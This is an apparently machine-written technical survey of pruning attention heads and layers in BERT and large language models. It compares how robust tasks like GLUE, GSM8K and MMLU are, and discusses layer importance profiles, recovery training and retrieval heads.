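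In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off all the attention heads in Jamba-Mini-1.6, a hybrid model with 51 billion parameters. Its score on a test of finding a specific sentence in a long text fell from 100% to zero. Its MMLU score fell by about 42 points, but its average GLUE score fell by only 6.6, even though most GLUE tasks compare two texts.

This fits the idea that such tasks need a connection between the texts more than attention itself. It isn't strong evidence, because Michalak and Abreu gave the model no GLUE examples to learn from, and its scores on any tasks it was already doing badly would have had little room to fall. A fixed-size summary evidently works less well for finding an exact sentence than for getting the gist of two short ones.

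Some other tasks also need attention, even when a model has the second route. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports removing the six full-attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller hybrid. MMLU fell from 48.9% to 21.4%, slightly below chance, and GSM8K fell from 35% to zero. HellaSwag fell from 51.6% to 34.1%, keeping about a third of its margin over chance. Removing the 18 linear-attention layers instead lowered HellaSwag to 26.8%, so that task depended more on the second route.

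Some tasks need both linear-attention and full-attention layers. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave the larger Qwen3.5-9B a short list of keys and values and asked for the value of one key. Removing the first block of linear-attention layers reduced accuracy from 100% to 1%, even though every full-attention layer was still in place. A later linear-attention block supplies the information that a full-attention layer uses to find the requested key. When Zeng and colleagues replaced that block's output with its output from a prompt asking for a different key, the model gave the other key's value 99% of the time.

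## Do the layers that hold the important heads predict robustness?

Tasks differ in how much they rely on attention, and they may also differ in which layers hold the heads they need. If a task's important heads are near the bottom of the network, pruning the top layers should hurt its performance little. The same pruning could ruin performance on a task whose important heads are near the top, even if both tasks rely on attention equally.

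### The layer profile

A layer profile is the share of a task's total head importance that falls in each layer. If $I_{l,h}$ is the importance of head *h* in layer *l*, the share of layer *l* is

$$P_l = \frac{\sum_h I_{l,h}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \sum_h I_{k,h}}$$

where *L* is the number of layers. The shares add up to 1. They only make sense if no score is negative, and they need raw scores, not ones scaled within each layer.

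Two numbers can summarise a profile, its centre and its concentration. Both come from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, who used them for a related purpose. They trained small classifiers to recover linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from BERT's vectors. Training also set a weight for each layer, and they summarised those weights. Applied to head importance, the centre is the average layer number, weighted by share:

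$$C = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,P_l$$

The concentration measures how far the profile is from an even spread:

$$K = \sum_{l=1}^{L} P_l \log(L\,P_l)$$

*K* is 0 if every layer has the same share and log *L* if one layer has everything, so a low *K* means a wide spread. Tenney and colleagues found that the weights for syntactic tasks tended to concentrate in a few layers, while information about meaning was generally spread across the network. But their weights show where a classifier can find information, not which heads BERT needs for a task.

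These summaries can miss differences that matter for pruning. In a 12-layer model, a task with half its importance in layer 1 and half in layer 12 has a centre of 6.5 and a *K* of log 6. A task with its importance split evenly between layers 6 and 7 has the same values, but removing the middle third of the model would affect the two tasks very differently. The standard deviation around the centre distinguishes them, since it is 5.5 layers for the first task and 0.5 for the second.

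### What a profile predicts

The hypothesis is that a task whose important heads are concentrated early, and one whose important heads are spread through the middle, should respond differently to head removal. Which task does better depends on which heads are removed. Take two invented tasks with these profiles over the bottom, middle and top thirds of a model:

- The "early" task has 70%, 20% and 10% of its importance there. Numbering the thirds from 1 to 3, its centre is 1.4 and its *K* is 0.30.
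- The "middle" task has 25%, 50% and 25%, with a centre of 2.0 and a *K* of 0.06.

If the importance of separate heads simply adds up, removing a third of the heads takes away these shares:

| Heads removed | Early task loses | Middle task loses |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | 10% | 25% |
| Middle third | 20% | 50% |
| Bottom third | 70% | 25% |
| A random third | 33% on average | 33% on average |

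The early task, whose important heads are in the lower layers, is more robust when pruning starts at the top and much less robust when it starts at the bottom. When heads are removed at random, the two tasks are equally robust on average. Every head has the same chance *p* of being removed, so the expected loss is a share *p* of the total importance, whatever the layer profile. If the importance of heads adds up, layer profiles can't explain why QNLI lost more than QQP when Budhraja and colleagues pruned BERT at random.

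The loss from pruning the least important heads first is harder to predict because it depends on how importance varies between heads as well as between layers. The early task might have several nearly useless heads in its bottom layers, and the profile would not show them.

Adding up importance is a rough approximation. *SliMOO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of sum for removing layers from large language models, but doesn't prune by it, because layers interact.

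A profile also shows how a task's importance is spread across the layers, but not how much there is in total. Suppose that removing all the heads would lower the early task's score by 40 points and the middle task's by only 10. Removing the top third of the layers would then lower the early task's score by 4 points and the middle task's by 2.5, so the early task would lose more even though only a tenth of its importance lies there.

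### When some heads are indispensable

Random pruning can still separate two tasks if one of them needs more heads that nothing else can replace. Suppose a task fails completely unless *k* particular heads all survive. If pruning removes a share *p* of the heads at random, the chance that the task survives is about

$$(1-p)^k$$

This is the earlier formula for redundancy with no backups.

| Share removed | 3 indispensable heads | 10 indispensable heads |
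|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 35% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |

The formula doesn't include which layers hold the indispensable heads, so their position matters only if pruning removes more heads from some layers than others. If all ten indispensable heads are in the bottom third of the layers, removing the top third of the layers is harmless, but after removing a random third of all heads, the task has less than a 2% chance of surviving.

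BERT doesn't seem to have many indispensable heads once recovery training has adjusted the rest of the model. With half its heads removed at random, it stayed within 1.7 points of its full accuracy on all four tasks Budhraja and colleagues tested. Each score is an average over three random selections of heads. A single selection that reduced a task to chance level would have lowered the average by at least nine points, so all three must have left the task largely intact. If a task had three indispensable heads, all three selections would spare them only about once in 500 times.

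### Removing attention from one part of BERT

To see whether position matters, Budhraja and colleagues also removed every head from chosen layers of BERT, left the feed-forward sublayers in place, and fine-tuned the model. The table gives the points of accuracy lost when they removed half of the 12 attention sublayers. For comparison, the last row gives the loss from removing half the heads at random.

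| Attention removed from | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top six layers | 2.7 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Bottom six | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Middle six | 3.6 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Top three and bottom three | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Odd-numbered layers | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Even-numbered layers | 2.2 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Random half of all heads | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

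There was no consistent difference between removing the top sublayers and removing the bottom ones. On MNLI, for example, removing the bottom six lowered the score by 1.7 points more than removing the top six, but removing the bottom three lowered it by 0.8 points less than removing the top three. Averaged over removals of one, three, six and eight sublayers, the difference between top and bottom was at most half a point on every task.

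The middle layers seemed to matter more. Budhraja and colleagues compared removing two, four, six or eight middle sublayers with removing the same number split between the top and bottom. Removing the middle sublayers was worse in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The extra loss averaged 2.1 points on SST-2, 2.0 on QNLI, 0.6 on MNLI and 0.1 on QQP, and correcting for chance doesn't change that order. On its face, this gives the hypothesis some support, because removing the same middle heads lowers scores more on some tasks than on others.

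But removing the middle six leaves six layers in a row without attention, while removing three at each end leaves two separate runs of three, so the comparison changes more than position. A fairer comparison is with the top six or the bottom six, which are also in a row. Without the middle six, MNLI and QQP lost no more than their average loss for those two sets, and QNLI lost only 0.4 points more. SST-2 is the exception, with a loss of 5.0 points against an average of 2.3. With eight in a row, however, SST-2 lost less without the middle eight (4.0 points) than without the top eight (4.4) or the bottom eight (4.9). These sets of eight overlap a good deal, so they are a weaker test of position. Still, much of the apparent importance of the middle could come from removing neighbouring layers together.

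The odd and even rows are hard to explain with any theory based on broad regions. Each setting removes two sublayers from every third of the model, so a profile over thirds predicts roughly equal losses, but QNLI lost 1.5 points in one case and 5.3 in the other. Either particular layers matter a lot, or the scores are noisier than they look. QNLI also lost more with four middle sublayers removed (5.5 points) than with six (4.6), which suggests some noise.

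Removing a random half of the heads hurt performance less than most of the other ways of removing the same number. Random removal almost always leaves some heads in every layer, and Michel and colleagues had found that a BERT layer can often work with just one. Leaving each layer a few heads may matter more than which layers lose the most, and a layer profile doesn't measure this.

QNLI allows a crude direct test of the prediction. Prasanna and colleagues found that the heads that survived importance-based pruning on this task tended to be in the early and middle layers, so removing the bottom attention sublayers should hurt more than removing the top ones. Budhraja and colleagues found that removing the bottom three lowered the QNLI score by 0.8 points, while removing the top three lowered it by 2.5. With six removed, the losses were equal, and with eight removed, the loss was 0.9 points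 larger for the bottom sublayers. This isn't the pattern the hypothesis predicts, but I wouldn't treat it as a refutation, because Prasanna and colleagues scaled their importance scores within each layer and the two groups fine-tuned their own copies of BERT.

### Removing the important positions in translation

Voita and colleagues found that pruning translation models tends to leave self-attention heads in lower layers and encoder-decoder heads in higher ones. Budhraja and colleagues tested whether keeping heads in those layers matters in their English–Russian model. For each amount of pruning, they built one model that kept more heads in those layers and another that kept more heads in the other layers. They chose which heads to keep within each layer at random.

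| Heads removed | BLEU, important positions favoured | BLEU, other positions favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Favouring the important positions helped slightly at three levels and hurt slightly at two. The standard deviation was about 0.2 BLEU, so most of these differences could be noise.

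However, the test is fairly mild, because no layer lost all its heads. At 75% pruning, the model that favoured the important positions kept three heads in each of those layers and one in each of the others, while the other model did the reverse. If one head per layer is nearly enough after recovery training, both models should do well even if position matters.

Budhraja and colleagues also varied which of three kinds of attention lost the most heads. They report that each choice gave the best score at least once, but in their published scores, cutting encoder heads the most never did. Cutting decoder self-attention the most was best at three of the four pruning levels. The differences were small until 82% of the heads were removed, when the model scored 27.83 BLEU with decoder self-attention cut the most and 26.95 with encoder-decoder attention cut the most. So it may be better to keep encoder-decoder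 heads, but the benefit appears only under extreme pruning.

### What recovery training hides

All these experiments included further training after pruning. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the important positions did matter in the original model, and that the remaining heads learned during that training to do what the pruned heads had done.

The translation results partly support this reply. Without retraining, Michel and colleagues found that removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads was catastrophic. With retraining, Budhraja and colleagues removed 75% of them, along with about half of the other heads, and lost only 0.3 BLEU. The models and languages differ, but the contrast is large. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) reports a similar effect within one study, on a summarisation task. Masking the highest-ranked heads in every layer of a trained model lowered ROUGE-L,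 a measure of overlap with a human summary, by 3.4%, but masking them during fine-tuning gave a result comparable to the full model's.

The best evidence is from Prasanna and colleagues, because it compares tasks. For each task, they compared the heads and feed-forward sublayers that importance pruning had kept with an unfavourable set of the same size, made of the parts it had rejected and topped up at random where necessary. They scored both sets immediately, and again after resetting the weights to BERT's pretrained values and fine-tuning. They also repeated the experiment with much smaller sets, which contained only 10–30% of the model's weights. Here are the average accuracies, with the favourable set first:

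| Task | Large sets, no retraining | Large sets, retrained | Small sets, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 76% and 60% | 80% and 80% | 76% and 77% |
| SST-2 | 84% and 62% | 87% and 86% | 84% and 83% |
| QNLI | 83% and 63% | 89% and 77% | 83% and 57% |

On MNLI and SST-2, retraining removed nearly all of a gap of 16 to 22 points, so a null result after retraining on these tasks is weak evidence about which parts the original model used. Retraining doesn't remove every difference, since on QNLI a 12-point gap remained between the large sets and a 26-point gap between the small ones. If QNLI depended strongly on heads at one end of BERT, I'd expect the experiments on top and bottom layers to show at least some sign of it. But the sets also contained feed-forward sublayers, which may explain part of the QNLI gap.

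Changes in the weights aren't enough to identify which layers compensate for pruning. Budhraja and colleagues removed whole attention sublayers, then measured how much the remaining attention weights changed during fine-tuning on MNLI. The average change differed by less than 10% between any two layers, and layers close to the removed ones didn't change more than distant ones. They conclude that compensation is spread roughly evenly over the remaining heads. That is plausible, but equal changes in weights needn't affect the answer equally.

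So the reply applies only to a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which a layer profile predicts losses when heads are masked without retraining. It doesn't support using the profile to predict how well a pruned model will do after retraining.

### Pruning maps for different tasks

Another way to look for a link is to prune BERT separately for several tasks and see which parts remain. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Pruning Redundant Mappings in Transformer Models via Spectral-Normalized Identity Prior*. They removed heads and feed-forward sublayers whose outputs stayed close to zero, and retrained the model after each round. They used spectral normalisation, which limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, to make small outputs easier to tell from large ones.

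Their maps for SST-2, MRPC and MNLI show which heads and feed-forward sublayers remain as pruning proceeds. Averaged over the heads in each layer, the three tasks look similar, but they lose different individual heads. On all three tasks, the feed-forward sublayers near the input and the output tended to be removed early, while the attention sublayers in the same layers did not. The differences between individual heads may have little to do with the tasks, since the surviving heads also vary between copies fine-tuned on the same task. Prasanna and colleagues attribute this variation to most heads having similarly low scores, which makes them about equally good candidates for removal.

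Although the maps look alike at the level of layers, the tasks tolerated different amounts of pruning. Allowing a performance loss of about 1%, Lin and colleagues could remove 57% of the attention and feed-forward parameters on SST-2, 47% on MRPC and 39% on MNLI. The position of the important heads doesn't easily explain these differences. The ranking also changed without spectral normalisation, when the figures were 30%, 40% and 32%, putting SST-2 last. Feed-forward sublayers hold two thirds of these parameters, so the percentages mostly reflect how many of those sublayers the model could lose.

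*Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (2022) describes much heavier pruning, which removed 95% of BERT's parameters while training the small model to imitate the full one. Here the maps do differ between tasks. The first attention sublayer survived on SST-2 and QNLI, but could be removed on QQP and on SQuAD, where the model marks the answer to a question in a passage. These differences don't match how robust the tasks were, because in each pair with a similar map, one task lost much less than the other. SST-2 lost 2.5 points and QNLI lost 5.4, while QQP lost 1.1 and SQuAD lost 5.8 (measured in F1).

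The maps also conflict with the idea that the middle layers are essential. The middle layers often lost their attention sublayers, while the first two layers usually kept theirs. Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, likewise found that removing four whole layers from the middle of BERT was about as safe as removing four from the top. Removing the bottom layers did the most damage in every model they tried. Unlike Budhraja and colleagues, they also removed the feed-forward sublayers, which may be why the bottom layers mattered more in their experiments. XLNet, another pretrained transformer, was much more sensitive than BERT to losing its middle layers, so a rule about position may not carry over even to a model of the same depth.

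What does carry over is the order of the tasks. These are the points of accuracy lost by BERT in five quite different kinds of pruning, all with further training:

| What was removed | QQP | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 90% of heads | 3.8 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 9.9 |
| Attention in the top eight layers | 1.9 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Attention in the bottom eight layers | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
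| Top six whole layers | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 95% of parameters, chosen by training | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

The figures for the top six whole layers are from Sajjad and colleagues, and the last row is from *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models*. QQP lost the least and QNLI the most in every row. Correcting for chance brings some tasks level, but QNLI still does worst. If the layers that hold the important heads were the main cause, pruning the bottom of the model instead of the top should have changed the order of the tasks. A property of the whole task, such as how much it relies on attention or how easy it is to relearn, seems a better explanation. The order isn't universal, though, because SST-2 lost slightly more than QNLI when attention was missing only from the middle six layers.

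### A test on many tasks

No published study appears to measure the layer profiles of many tasks and then check whether they predict robustness to pruning. The closest is *SliMOO*, which maps how much removing each layer of a large language model affects general text, knowledge questions, mathematics and code. Li, Xu and colleagues used the map to guide a search for layers to prune. When they removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-70B, the average mathematics score was 34.4% with the guided search and 32.7% with the same search without the map. The corresponding code scores were 39.1% and 36.0%. Measuring each layer's importance therefore helps somewhat in choosing what to remove, but the study doesn't test whether a task's robustness depends on whether its important layers are early, late or widely spread.

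*From Parameters to Performance* (2025) used regressions to predict the benchmark scores of many language models from their dimensions, and found that the number of layers mattered more for some benchmarks than others. Pruning layers then caused large losses on benchmarks where depth had mattered, including HellaSwag, and small losses on MMLU. The regressions therefore successfully predicted the effects of pruning across several tasks, but the result concerns how many layers a model has, not which layers hold the important heads.

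The BERT results can't answer this question because they cover only four tasks. Two unrelated rankings of four tasks agree perfectly one time in 24, and a researcher could try different importance scores, summaries of the profile and orders of removal until something matched. A convincing test would need a dozen or more tasks on one set of weights, with the profiles and the order of removal fixed in advance. It would also have to remove heads from each region, both with and without recovery training, and check whether the profile predicts anything that total importance doesn't.

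## Depth and task in large language models

Pruning results are easier to interpret for large decoder-only models than for BERT because a single set of weights handles every task, and researchers can score the model before recovery training hides the effect of removing a part. But most of these experiments remove whole layers, which takes out the feed-forward sublayers along with the attention heads.

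### Removing one layer at a time

Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and did not retrain it. Their tasks included MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems:

| Task | What counts as the answer | Largest loss | Layers whose removal hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The most probable option | 30 points | Early |
| Key-value retrieval | The most probable option | 80 points | The first few |
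| MathQA | The most probable option | 6 points | Early, with small losses into the middle |
| GSM8K | A written solution | About 60 points | Middle, and either early or deep |

The last entry is vague because Song and colleagues draw different conclusions about GSM8K from two experiments. They conclude from one, on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, that the task depends on middle and deep layers, but from the other, on LLaMA-3.1-8B and a version of it trained on a stronger model's solutions, that it depends on shallow and middle layers. The sensitive layers in Qwen3-8B were far apart. Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 caused large drops, the largest more than 50 points.

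Removing the first few layers reveals little about what a particular task needs, because almost every task depends on them. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen-2.5-7B could not write coherent text without layer 1, nor could Llama-3.1-8B without its earliest layers. HellaSwag and key-value retrieval therefore seem to have no task-specific layers, while GSM8K also needs some later layers. MathQA is harder to classify, because its six-point loss may just mean that the model scored little above chance before pruning.

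The pattern for one task can also change with the model and the prompt. Song and colleagues found that removing certain middle layers, especially 8 and 10, hurt key-value retrieval in LLaMA-1 7B, an older model of similar size. Removing layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B reduced its accuracy on a set of science questions less when the prompt included supporting facts, and the benefit was largest for the middle and deeper layers.

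### One exam, three ways of scoring

GSM8K differs from the other three tasks both in what it requires and in how Song and colleagues scored it. To see how much scoring matters, they scored MMLU in three ways after removing single layers. The first two methods, described earlier, were comparing the options' probabilities and letting the model write its answer. The third scores an answer by how probable its tokens are as a continuation of the question.

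With either probability-based scoring method, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. Removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial losses when the model had to write its answer. The exam was the same each time, and both LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B showed this pattern.

A layer profile therefore depends on both the task and the scoring method. Choosing among four options can hide damage that appears when the model must pick each token from its whole vocabulary. The contrast between HellaSwag and GSM8K is weak evidence that commonsense is "shallow" and reasoning is "deep". A fair comparison needs tasks with the same answer format, either all written or all multiple choice.

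### The layers that arithmetic needs

Nepal and colleagues switched off each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in turn and had the models write answers to maths problems from GSM8K and MATH500 and to trivia questions from TriviaQA. Switching off layer 23 of 28 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of 32 in Llama, reduced accuracy on the maths problems by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were only 10–30%, and no single layer stood out.

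The damaged models still wrote fluently. When asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 0.4 pages a minute, Qwen without layer 23 set up the right division but got 2,400 minutes instead of 300.

However, a trivia answer is only a few words long, while a maths solution can run to hundreds of tokens, so length could still explain the difference. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) provide two checks in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. On XSUM, where the model summarises a news article, removing a single layer did little harm unless it made the model's writing break down in general. They also gave Llama 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Accuracy dropped substantially when they removed layers near the middle, roughly where GSM8K scores dropped too. So some layers seem to matter for arithmetic itself, even when the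 model has to write only one digit.

But "maths layer" is probably too narrow a name for them. Nepal and colleagues had identified layer 23 of Qwen as critical for maths, and Shrestha and colleagues found that removing it also sharply increased the number of unmatched brackets in the code Qwen wrote. The layer may do something more general that both maths and bracket matching require.

A layer can also be critical without containing critical heads, so a layer profile based only on heads would miss it. Nepal and colleagues switched off the attention and feed-forward sublayers separately. Both mattered in Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15. In Llama's layer 18, removing attention had little effect, but removing the feed-forward sublayer did nearly as much damage as removing the whole layer.

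Nepal and colleagues suggest that the critical layers are where the model reorganises its tokens. They clustered the vectors in each layer and compared the clusters with those in the first layer. On maths text, the similarity fell sharply around layers 20–25 in Qwen and 13–18 in Llama, while on trivia it hardly changed. This evidence is preliminary because each result comes from one long prompt.

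### Whether later training moves the critical layers

Companies usually train a language model further after pretraining. Nepal and colleagues tested four versions of each model: the pretrained one, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's solutions, and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The same layers were critical in all four versions and across MATH500's five levels of difficulty.

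Pretraining therefore seems to determine which layers a model uses for arithmetic, at least in these two families at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Song and colleagues argue that training on a stronger model's solutions spreads reasoning more evenly over the layers, but when they removed single layers, the trained LLaMA was only slightly more robust to losing deep layers and was still vulnerable to losing early and middle ones.

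The position of the critical layers varies a lot between model families. Llama's are about halfway up the network, Qwen's are about four fifths of the way up, and Shrestha and colleagues found Mistral's sharp drops in other places. A rule such as "keep the deep layers for reasoning" would therefore protect the critical layers in Qwen-2.5-7B but not in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Pruning with one task's layers and testing on another

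Single-layer removal shows which layers a task misses most, but pruning removes many at once. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, pruned a quarter of Llama-3-8B step by step, each time removing the part whose loss hurt accuracy least on a chosen set of examples. They did no recovery training. Some of their results, in percent, show what happens when the examples come from a different task:

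| Source of the examples | HellaSwag | BoolQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 78.9 | 82.0 | 65.1 |
| The task itself | 71.5 | 84.0 | 63.0 |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 73.6 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| C4, ordinary web text | 60.2 | 53.4 | 28.5 |

The model kept 95% of its margin over chance on MMLU when MMLU questions guided the pruning, about half when science questions did, and 9% when web text did. Results on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, also depended heavily on what guided the pruning. So the model can lose a quarter of its layers with little effect on MMLU, but the layers it can lose differ from task to task. HellaSwag is an exception, since its score was slightly higher when ARC-Easy guided the pruning than when HellaSwag did. This can happen because removing layers step by step may miss the best combination.

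These results also weaken an earlier suggestion that reasoning needs every layer. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* found that pruning Llama-2-70B hurt GSM8K and HellaSwag immediately, while MMLU held up. That study chose which layers to remove by how little they changed their input. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose them by accuracy instead, Llama-3-8B stayed above 75% on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers removed, and GSM8K barely fell after the first two removals. A layer that changes its input only slightly can still be essential if later layers amplify the change. Layer 16 of the language model OLMo was one such layer, and removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets.

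### Why attention in higher layers is often cheaper to remove

*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* offers a reason why heads near the top should matter less. It measures how alike the vectors *h* at *n* positions are by their average cosine similarity:

$$\text{Sim}(H) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that all the vectors point in almost the same direction. Suppose this is so, and that normalisation has also made them equally long. Each vector is then a common part *u* plus a small difference *e_j*, and the match between the query at position *i* and the key at position *j* is

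$$q_i\cdot k_j = q_i\cdot W_K u + q_i\cdot W_K e_j$$

The first term is the same for every *j*, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change a softmax. If the second term is negligible, every position gets the weight 1/*n*. The head then averages vectors that were already nearly identical, so where it attends makes almost no difference to its output.

The conclusion holds in the limit where the vectors at different positions become identical, but real models may not be close enough to that limit. A large *W_K* can magnify small differences between the vectors, and in most current models the distance between positions also affects how queries match keys. As evidence, *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* cites a score that compares each token's vector before and after a layer. That score measures how much the layer changes a vector, not how similar the vectors at different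 positions are.

The experiments support the practical advice better than the explanation. They removed the query and key matrices from eight of LLaMA-3.1-8B's layers, so that each position received only its own value vector and nothing from other positions. Without recovery training, accuracy in percent was:

| Layers without attention between positions | WinoGrande | BoolQ | MMLU | Average of six tests |
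|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 82 | 65 | 66 |
| Bottom eight | 50 | 38 | 23 | 33 |
| Eight mostly middle layers, from 12 to 26 | 53 | 62 | 23 | 40 |
| Layers 23–30 | 72 | 80 | 58 | 59 |
| Top eight | 73 | 82 | 59 | 60 |

The models without attention in the bottom or middle layers were at or near chance on all three tests shown. Their BoolQ scores of 38% and 62% are what a model gets by always answering "no" or always answering "yes". The model without middle-layer attention has a higher average only because "yes" is the correct answer more often on BoolQ.

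Position has a much clearer effect here than Budhraja and colleagues found in BERT, where it made no consistent difference whether the top or bottom attention sublayers were removed. Recovery training may account for much of the contrast, since their BERT had it and this model didn't. Damage at the bottom also affects every later layer, so a large loss there doesn't prove that the bottom heads perform computation specific to the task.

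Removing the top heads did little harm only on multiple-choice tests. Removing attention from the top eight layers cut GSM8K from 49.7% to 1.3% and TriviaQA from 70.6% to 12.4%. Multiplying the output of each affected sublayer by a suitable factor recovered most of this loss, bringing GSM8K back to 36.2% and TriviaQA to 61.5%. The best factor was 0.8 in the top layer and between 0 and 0.2 in the other seven.

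Those factors are hard to reconcile with the uniform-attention argument. If the vectors in the top layers were nearly identical, averaging them would give almost the same result as using one, and the factors should have been close to 1. Factors near 0 mean that the model did better with almost no output from these sublayers than with unmixed values. More likely, many of the heads originally added very little, perhaps because they attended mostly to the uninformative marker at the start of the text.

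The effect of position can also vary by task. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* reports removing attention from the early, middle or late third of Falcon-H1, another hybrid model. Early removal generally did more damage than late removal, but removing attention from the middle third reduced the GSM8K score to zero. Because the feed-forward sublayers stayed in place, these results are better evidence about attention than results from removing whole layers.

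### The label "reasoning heads"

Song and colleagues also masked heads one by one in some of the layers that had seemed important:

| Model and task | Layer | Largest loss from one head |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B, key-value retrieval | 8 | 5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 35 | About 60 points |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B trained on a stronger model's solutions, GSM8K | 12 | 3 points |
| The same | 18 | 1.5 points |
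| The same | 30 | 0.8 points |

The smallest losses could easily be noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a loss of 0.8 points is about ten answers, and this was the largest loss among 32 heads. Masking some heads in layer 18 raised the score.

The 60-point loss in Qwen3-8B is too large to dismiss, but the position of the heads responsible makes it doubtful that they are "reasoning heads", as Song and colleagues call them. They are in layer 35, the last of the model's 36 layers (numbered from 0), so their output cannot reach another attention sublayer while the model is processing the same token. It can only affect which token comes next.

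Such a head might still help with reasoning, since each written token becomes input for the next step. But a model that picks tokens badly will fail GSM8K whether or not it can reason, for instance by repeating itself or never stating a final answer. In the rescaling results, LLaMA-3.1-8B lost nearly all its GSM8K score when its top layers produced outputs of the wrong size, and a simple correction restored most of it, so a collapsed score doesn't always mean the ability is gone. The label would be justified only if masking the same heads hurt sums with one-token answers but spared long, easy writing such as a summary.

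The number of heads involved is uncertain too. Qwen3-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which four neighbouring heads have separate queries but share their keys and values. Song and colleagues found that masking different heads in the same group caused similar losses, and took this as a sign that the groups are specialised. But if four heads did the same job, masking one should do little harm, because the other three could still do it. Either each of the four does something the model needs, or masking one also disturbs what the group shares, in which case all four results would reflect the same disturbance.

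### Retrieval heads

Some of the heads that reasoning tasks need may just be looking things up. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. They counted a token as copied by a head if the model was writing that token while the head gave its largest weight to the same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence it copies in this way:

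$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copies}}{\text{tokens in the hidden sentence}}$$

Only about 3–6% of attention heads had a retrieval score above 0.1. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads took every model tested below 50% on finding the sentence, while masking random heads did much less harm. Like the layers critical for maths, these heads seem to form during pretraining. Retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its further-trained versions, but below 0.1 between different model families.

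Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on other tasks with its retrieval heads masked. GSM8K and MMLU scores fell significantly when the model wrote out its reasoning, but hardly changed when it gave only an answer. The answer-only result may mean little on GSM8K, where models tend to do badly without written steps, but it is more informative on MMLU. The errors suggest that the model could no longer pick up important details of the question. A head can therefore be essential for written maths because it copies numbers from the problem, even if it does no calculation.

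*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a copying test can miss retrieval heads that retrieve by meaning, and that the heads it finds don't carry over well to other kinds of text. *Not All Heads Matter* (2024) uses a broader test that requires some reasoning about the hidden text, and reports that the heads this test finds partly overlap with the ordinary retrieval heads.

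### Heads that many tasks share

If many tasks use the same heads, the important heads for each task should be distributed similarly across the layers. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2023), Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues calculated the gradient score for all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, a 64-layer model from 2022, on 14 tasks. The important heads were mostly in the intermediate layers on every task. The researchers could remove about 70% of the heads without retraining, starting with the least important, before average accuracy fell much.

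That average probably overstates how robust the model was. On two of the tasks, accuracy without examples in the prompt rose after 70% of the heads were removed, which can happen when a model could barely do the task before pruning.

The rankings of heads for different tasks were related, but not closely. With five solved examples in the prompt, the rank correlation between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.47, where 1 means identical rankings. The ranking for ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task with long passages, was the least like the others. Yet Bansal and colleagues report that the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD overlapped by 71% with those for COPA and by 76% with those for WinoGrande, two commonsense tasks.

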